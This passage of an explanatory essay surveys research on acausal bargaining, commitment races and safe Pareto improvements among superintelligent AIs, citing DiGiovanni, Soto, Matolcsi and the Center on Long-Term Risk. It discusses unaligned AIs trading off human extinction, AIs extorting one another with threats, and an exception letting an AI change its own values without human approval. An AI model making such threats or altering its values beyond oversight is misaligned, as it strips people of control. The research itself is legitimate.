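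Those doubts matter more for a civilisation that wants to secure protection for itself. It has to believe that resolving now to contribute later is evidence that others will actually contribute. A commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* questions this step. A resolution made today is only an intention, and our descendants will decide whether to contribute when they know far more than we do. Their decision will be evidence about other successful civilisations at that stage, but it may not be evidence about civilisations in our present position.

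DiGiovanni raises a similar problem for rivals on Earth. Suppose Alice and Bob are racing to build superintelligence. If both hurry, disaster is certain. If only one hurries, that one has an 80 percent chance of winning, and if neither does, the odds are even. If the winner shares nothing, this is a game of chicken. Alice and Bob might each promise that if both slow down, the winner will share the future with the loser. DiGiovanni calls such a promise "cheap talk", because neither can bind whoever eventually wins, who may not be Alice or Bob and will no longer need the loser's cooperation.

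*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggests that a civilisation try to ensure its future AIs will cooperate in this way. By doing so, it joins the group of civilisations that genuinely try, all of which benefit from the ones that succeed. A half-hearted attempt would be evidence that others are half-hearted too. Trying to shape the AIs is more convincing than merely resolving to cooperate, because changing how an AI is built can affect what it later does.

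### Competing offers

An AI would also compare sparing its makers with its other uses for the planet. Simulations that reward nothing don't affect its decision, since it gets the same from them either way. But if other civilisations, or other unaligned AIs, ran just as many simulations and offered ten planets for dismantling Earth, the two offers would cancel out, and the AI would keep the planet for itself. Matolcsi thinks civilisations friendly to humans have at least as much reason to simulate this moment in history as anyone else, but there is no way to check who is running the simulations.

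Even a friendly payer can weaken the incentive to spare people by also rewarding a lesser outcome. Matolcsi would pay two planets to an AI that killed everyone but kept copies of their minds running in a virtual world, provided the copies had experiences like those of living people. Running the copies would take almost none of the AI's resources, so this option is worth about 2σ planets to it. Sparing people is worth 10σ − (1 − σ), which is more only if σ is above 1 in 9. If σ is 20 percent, sparing people is worth 1.2 planets and keeping only the copies is worth 0.4. At 10 percent, the values are 0.1 and 0.2, so the smaller payment has made killing everyone the better choice for the AI.

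If developers came to trust this insurance, it could make the race on Earth worse. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state agrees to pause only if losing control would be bad enough. Life on one spared planet is less bad than extinction, so states could have less reason to pause. Matolcsi warns against complacency, because the AI would still take everything beyond Earth.

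## Can the problem be left to the superintelligence?

If civilisations ever bargain, either directly or by predicting each other, their superintelligences will probably do the bargaining. A superintelligence that shared our values should be better at it than we are, so perhaps people can ignore the universe-wide problem for now and concentrate on building such a system safely. But a superintelligence might be unable to undo a mistake that it or its makers had made earlier. Researchers also disagree about whether more capable agents reach agreement more easily.

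### Whether smarter agents agree more easily

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, expects capable agents to coordinate well. Martín Soto, an AI safety researcher, doubts it.

Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky disagree partly about updateless agents, which follow the policy that looked best given their earlier beliefs. Kokotajlo feared that such agents would commit before learning much. Yudkowsky replied that being updateless stops information from harming an agent. He argued that it can safely learn anything, because it will respond to each discovery as its earlier self would have wanted. It would have a reason to stay ignorant only if someone punished it for learning, and the punisher would lose by doing so.

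Soto accepts that updateless agents can learn. But they have to decide beforehand which discoveries will change what they do, and the best decision depends on what they believe at the start. Two agents that each expect a timid rival can therefore still clash.

Soto also questions whether a superintelligence will be clever enough to get round any such problem. Beating a human at Go gets easier as an AI improves, but beating a copy of itself does not, because the copy improves too. Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing the copy. As both sides become more capable, they get better both at finding agreements and at tricking each other out of a slightly larger share. Agreement will become easy if the first skill grows much faster than the second, but that is a further assumption. Soto thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligences will coordinate easily from the outset.

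The comparison with Go is limited because a Go player wins only if the other loses, whereas both sides in a bargain want to avoid a war. Greater intelligence may therefore help considerably without guaranteeing that they agree.

### Learning and giving way

Soto describes a trade-off between learning from information and being exploitable through it. In the game of chicken, an agent that watches its rival can avoid a crash but is easier to bully into swerving, while one that refuses to look risks a crash. Even thinking about a rival can expose an agent to pressure, as Kokotajlo also warned.

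The agent could try learning everything first and then ignoring whatever would make it exploitable. Soto replies that its choice of what to ignore would depend on what it had learned, so others could still influence it. If the choice didn't depend on what it had learned, the agent would be following its initial beliefs.

*Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, gives an example that shows how much those beliefs matter. Alice plays chicken against a driver who can predict her perfectly. She gets 0 if the other driver swerves and she doesn't, −1 if she swerves, and −10 if they crash. An ordinary driver swerves if they predict that Alice never will, and otherwise drives straight. A "crazy" driver always drives straight.

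| Alice's policy | Against an ordinary driver | Against a crazy driver | Average if 1 in 20 is crazy | Average if 1 in 5 is crazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never yield | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Yield if the other drives on | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Alice should refuse to yield if fewer than one driver in ten is crazy. She has to estimate that number before she meets anyone, and two careful agents could reach different estimates.

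Some of Soto's critics suggest refusing to yield just often enough that bullying gains nothing. In the earlier payoff table for chicken, a driver who has committed gets 4 if you swerve and 1 if you crash. If you drive on more than a third of the time, the committed driver averages less than the 3 that each driver could have had by waiting. You lose only about a third of a point per encounter. Soto replies that the other side may have a different idea of fairness and punish you for acting on yours, which is how the two AIs with different bargaining rules ended up at war.

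### Two claims on one pie

The LessWrong post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* is more optimistic. It argues that AIs are under little time pressure, since an AI only has to commit before it simulates the others and can think for as long as it likes until then. Each AI would commit to a demand that it expected to be compatible with the others' demands, and to a mild punishment for any AI that took too much.

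In the post's example, two AIs each demand 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys anything the other has above 49 percent, plus another half a percentage point for every point its own share falls short of 51. The punishments provoke further punishments, but each round is smaller than the last, and each AI ends up with 47 percent.

The extra punishment is meant to discourage gambling. Without it, an AI could demand 70 percent at no risk to itself, because it would get 70 if the other wanted only 30, and would still get 49 if the other wanted 51.

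A small overlap between demands does little damage, but a larger one does much more. By the same rule, two demands of 60 percent leave each side with 20 percent, and two demands of two-thirds leave both with nothing. The scheme therefore works only if the AIs make similar guesses about what is fair.

The post's author lost confidence in the argument within days. On 13 April 2025, the author gave it only a 75 percent chance of working, because an AI might accidentally imagine a rival in enough detail to be influenced before it had committed. Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An AI might make an exception for rivals that bound themselves before they knew about the exception. This seems harmless to the AI, since the exception cannot have encouraged them. But if many AIs reason this way, those that bind themselves blindly win, so AIs again race to commit.

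One critic thought commitment races would still end fairly. The critic argued that refusing an unfair demand punishes the agent that chose to bind itself to it, even if that agent has since become completely unresponsive, and that if enough agents refuse, fewer will bind themselves this way. The author thought this might be right but was no longer sure. The author still claims that the scheme can stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster, but this falls far short of showing that the whole problem is easy.

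### Why alignment does not prevent a clash

A well-aligned AI tries to do what its developers want, but it may still fail to reach agreement with an AI that wants something else. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* compares this to the Cuban Missile Crisis. The American and Soviet governments would both have considered nuclear war a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to starting one. Two well-aligned AIs could similarly go to war because they disagreed about what was fair, or because one mistook the other's threat for a bluff.

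Superintelligences could try to settle such a dispute by choosing a common rule. But any rule will favour one side, so they would first have to bargain over which rule to use. They would also have to bargain over any rule for making that choice. They might escape this regress by reasoning together about what a good rule requires, but training may not produce AIs inclined to do so.

Separately trained AIs are more likely to have incompatible ideas of fairness. The Center cites human evidence from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Average offers from Western university students are usually between 42 and 48 percent, while the averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent. Most studies find less cooperation when people from different cultures play each other, although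 distrust of strangers could also explain that.

### Why developers might agree more easily

The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that developers may be better placed to settle these questions than the AIs they build, because developers know less about who would gain from each rule. Suppose two AIs would get 3 and 1 under one bargaining rule, 1 and 3 under another, and nothing if they follow different rules. AIs that know this may each insist on the rule that favours them. Developers who can't tell which rule favours their AI expect 2 from either, so they have no reason to hold out for one. Developers, being human, also tend to care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about getting a slightly larger share of the universe.

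Developers could make their systems compatible, for example by using similar rewards and training environments or common guidelines for high-stakes bargaining. Such an agreement would be easier to enforce than a treaty to slow down, because a developer that broke it would make its own AI more likely to end up in a conflict. Developers could also build one system together. If they all took part, this would end bargaining among Earth's AIs. But a joint project is harder to run, and the Center notes that the shared AI might still have to bargain acausally.

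Success isn't certain. In a close race, each developer may settle on a design before seeing what the other has chosen. Few developers know about the problem, and as they learn more, they may see which rules would favour them.

Earth's developers know even less about which rule would favour them in dealings with aliens than in dealings with each other, which should make them more impartial. But they can't talk to developers on other planets, and two impartial civilisations could still choose different rules. Acting before the superintelligence exists would therefore help more with conflicts among Earth's AIs than with conflicts between planets.

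### Keeping commitments open

One planet can postpone irreversible commitments without anyone else's consent. But it then has to give way to agents that have already committed, as in the earlier game of chicken.

Postponing every commitment would also rule out the deals, described earlier, that work only while both sides are uncertain. In an example from Forethought, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an even chance of winning a contest that leaves the winner with 10,000 and the loser with 1. If each values resources logarithmically, the gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each, fifty times as much. But once either side was more than about 92 percent sure of winning, it would refuse an even split. It might also break an agreement it had already made, and nobody yet knows how to make such an agreement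 binding.

It would therefore make more sense to postpone threats and rigid demands than to postpone every binding agreement.

When an AI does have to commit, it could still revise its policy later. Macé and colleagues call this open-minded updatelessness. When the AI thinks of a possibility it had not considered, it works out what it should have believed at the start had it known of that possibility. It then follows the policy that would have been best given those beliefs.

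Suppose Alice has never considered that another driver might be crazy, and she resolves never to yield. When a driver fails to swerve, it occurs to her that the driver may be crazy. If she sticks to her resolution, she will crash. An open-minded Alice might decide that she should have given crazy drivers a 20 percent chance from the start, which would make yielding the better policy.

An ordinary driver who foresees this can drive straight to make Alice think of crazy drivers. She then loses 1, but she would have lost nothing against that driver if she had never revised her policy. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always follow the policy that its revised beliefs rank best and also be safe from such tricks. They would accept some exploitation, since Alice loses 1 on average by yielding and 2 by never yielding.

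Demski argues in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) that fixed beliefs can also stop an agent from acting on what it learns. To learn, an agent must start by giving some probability to many strange possibilities. Suppose it gives a one-in-a-million chance to a world of lizards that pay a billion dollars to any agent that would refuse the counterfactual mugging described earlier. A policy of refusing is then worth $1,000 on average, while a policy of paying is worth $450. An updateless agent will therefore refuse to pay, even after a thousand years on Earth without seeing one of these lizards.

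Demski thinks an agent should revise its initial beliefs as it learns what they should have been, but has no exact rule for when. Being open-minded also doesn't remove the pressure to commit early. Macé and colleagues note that an agent might choose to become closed-minded if others found a fixed policy easier to predict, since its commitment would then be more effective.

### Making failed threats harmless

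A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. DiGiovanni considers SPIs unusually reliable because the agents don't have to agree on what is fair (*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026). They still make the same demands, but a failure to agree does less damage.

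One kind of SPI is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that an AI adopts to draw threats away from what its makers care about. Suppose a threatener demands 10 units of resources from an AI. If the AI refuses, the threatener will do 50 units of damage and lose 2 units itself. The AI gives in 70 percent of the time.

The AI's makers now give it a strong dislike of something harmless, such as blue paint on an uninhabited moon. The AI gives in to threats to paint the moon exactly as often as it did to the original threat. The threatener loses 1.9 if it paints the moon, slightly less than if it does real damage, so it switches to threatening to paint the moon.

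| Average per threat | Real damage | Blue moon |
|---|---|---|
| Makers' loss when the AI gives in | 7 | 7 |
| Makers' loss when it refuses | 15 | 0 |
| Makers' total loss | 22 | 7 |
| Threatener's gain from demands | 7 | 7 |
| Threatener's cost of carrying out threats | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Threatener's net gain | 6.4 | 6.43 |

The makers are much better off, and the threatener is slightly better off. The threatener still gets resources by making threats, so the surrogate goal makes extortion less destructive but doesn't stop it.

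This works only if the AI doesn't refuse more often now that refusing is harmless to its makers. If it gave in to threats against the moon 69 percent of the time, the threatener would gain only about 6.3, so it would go back to threatening real damage. The threatener must also believe that the AI will respond the same way to both threats. There would be more room for doubt if the threatener lost only 1 by painting the moon. It would then still prefer that threat as long as the AI gave in at least 68 percent of the time.

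DiGiovanni has not settled exactly what it means for an AI's demands to stay the same. An AI that demands 60 percent of a resource whether or not the other side accepts an SPI seems to satisfy the condition. But if it would have demanded only 50 percent had it known from the start that the other side would refuse, then the hope of an SPI has raised its demand.

In another kind of SPI, the agents make their usual demands but agree to honour the result of a simulated war if they can't reach a deal. In the earlier clash between two fairness rules, a real war left both AIs with nothing. If each had an even chance of winning a simulated war for the whole resource, each would have an expected utility of one half, even while they still disagreed about fairness.

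The agents might disagree about which SPI to use, which would create a new bargaining problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes conditions under which self-interest would lead them to choose the same SPI. Each would then do at least as well as if it had given in to the other's demand. In the fairness example, this would guarantee A a utility of 2/3 and B a utility of 1/2.

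But the result assumes that each agent can check the other's program, including how it would have responded to different commitments. It also assumes that agents choose their programs independently and don't expect those who refuse an SPI to bargain harder. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies SPIs based on commitments that others can verify afterwards. This might suit civilisations that meet, but those that never meet can't check anything even then. A surrogate goal could still protect a civilisation from threats by others it will never meet, if they can predict its AI well enough to know about the goal. They would need to predict the AI fairly well to threaten it at all.

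### How early choices could rule this out

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default, but thinks people or early AIs could accidentally prevent it. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal, so the surviving AI could never adopt one. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI has no way to consult people. Developers may hesitate to include it, because an AI could misuse permission to change its own values.

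It may also matter whether an AI adopts a surrogate goal before or after it fixes its demands. An AI that already dislikes blue moons has a reason to avoid provoking threats to paint moons blue. An AI that fixed its demands first would have had no such reason when choosing them, and other agents might refuse to cooperate. A superintelligence that discovered surrogate goals late could therefore find that its earlier commitments had made them useless.

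Chi Nguyen, who co-wrote the introduction to ECL discussed earlier, similarly worries that an AI's views on decision theory may depend on accidents of its training, and that its developers may not care enough to notice. Nguyen suggests testing how these views vary with models' capabilities and training. It might also help to warn AIs early that some actions could make their choices less correlated with those of distant agents. If an AI will not share its makers' values, giving it goals with diminishing returns could make it more willing to trade. Nguyen is not very excited about any of the existing proposals, partly because people may have little influence over an AI they don't control.

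### Whether anyone knows enough to act

Another researcher replied to Nguyen that decision theory has too many open problems for people to solve in time. On this view, it would be reckless to build a human theory into an AI that will make decisions with enormous consequences, and people should instead make AIs good at philosophy and let them solve decision theory before they make such decisions. Nguyen largely agrees. But the plan depends on the AI waiting until it has finished thinking, and a commitment race would discourage it from waiting.

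The state of the research supports some caution. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* reports that outside experts at a February workshop asked for more work on the basic concepts behind safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). The Center is now testing whether models make commitments that would rule out SPIs, and is building a benchmark of how well they reason about SPIs. Very few people work on the subject. DiGiovanni finds current models mostly poor at this reasoning, and warns that attempts to protect SPIs could have large, harmful side effects. The agenda therefore focuses on finding clear mistakes in how models reason, and its only requests to AI companies are for low-effort steps that keep options open.

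Leaving the choice of a fairness rule or a surrogate goal to the superintelligence seems reasonable, because nobody knows enough to make it today. Developers can still avoid giving early AIs the power to make irreversible threats, and check whether their safety rules would block a surrogate goal later.
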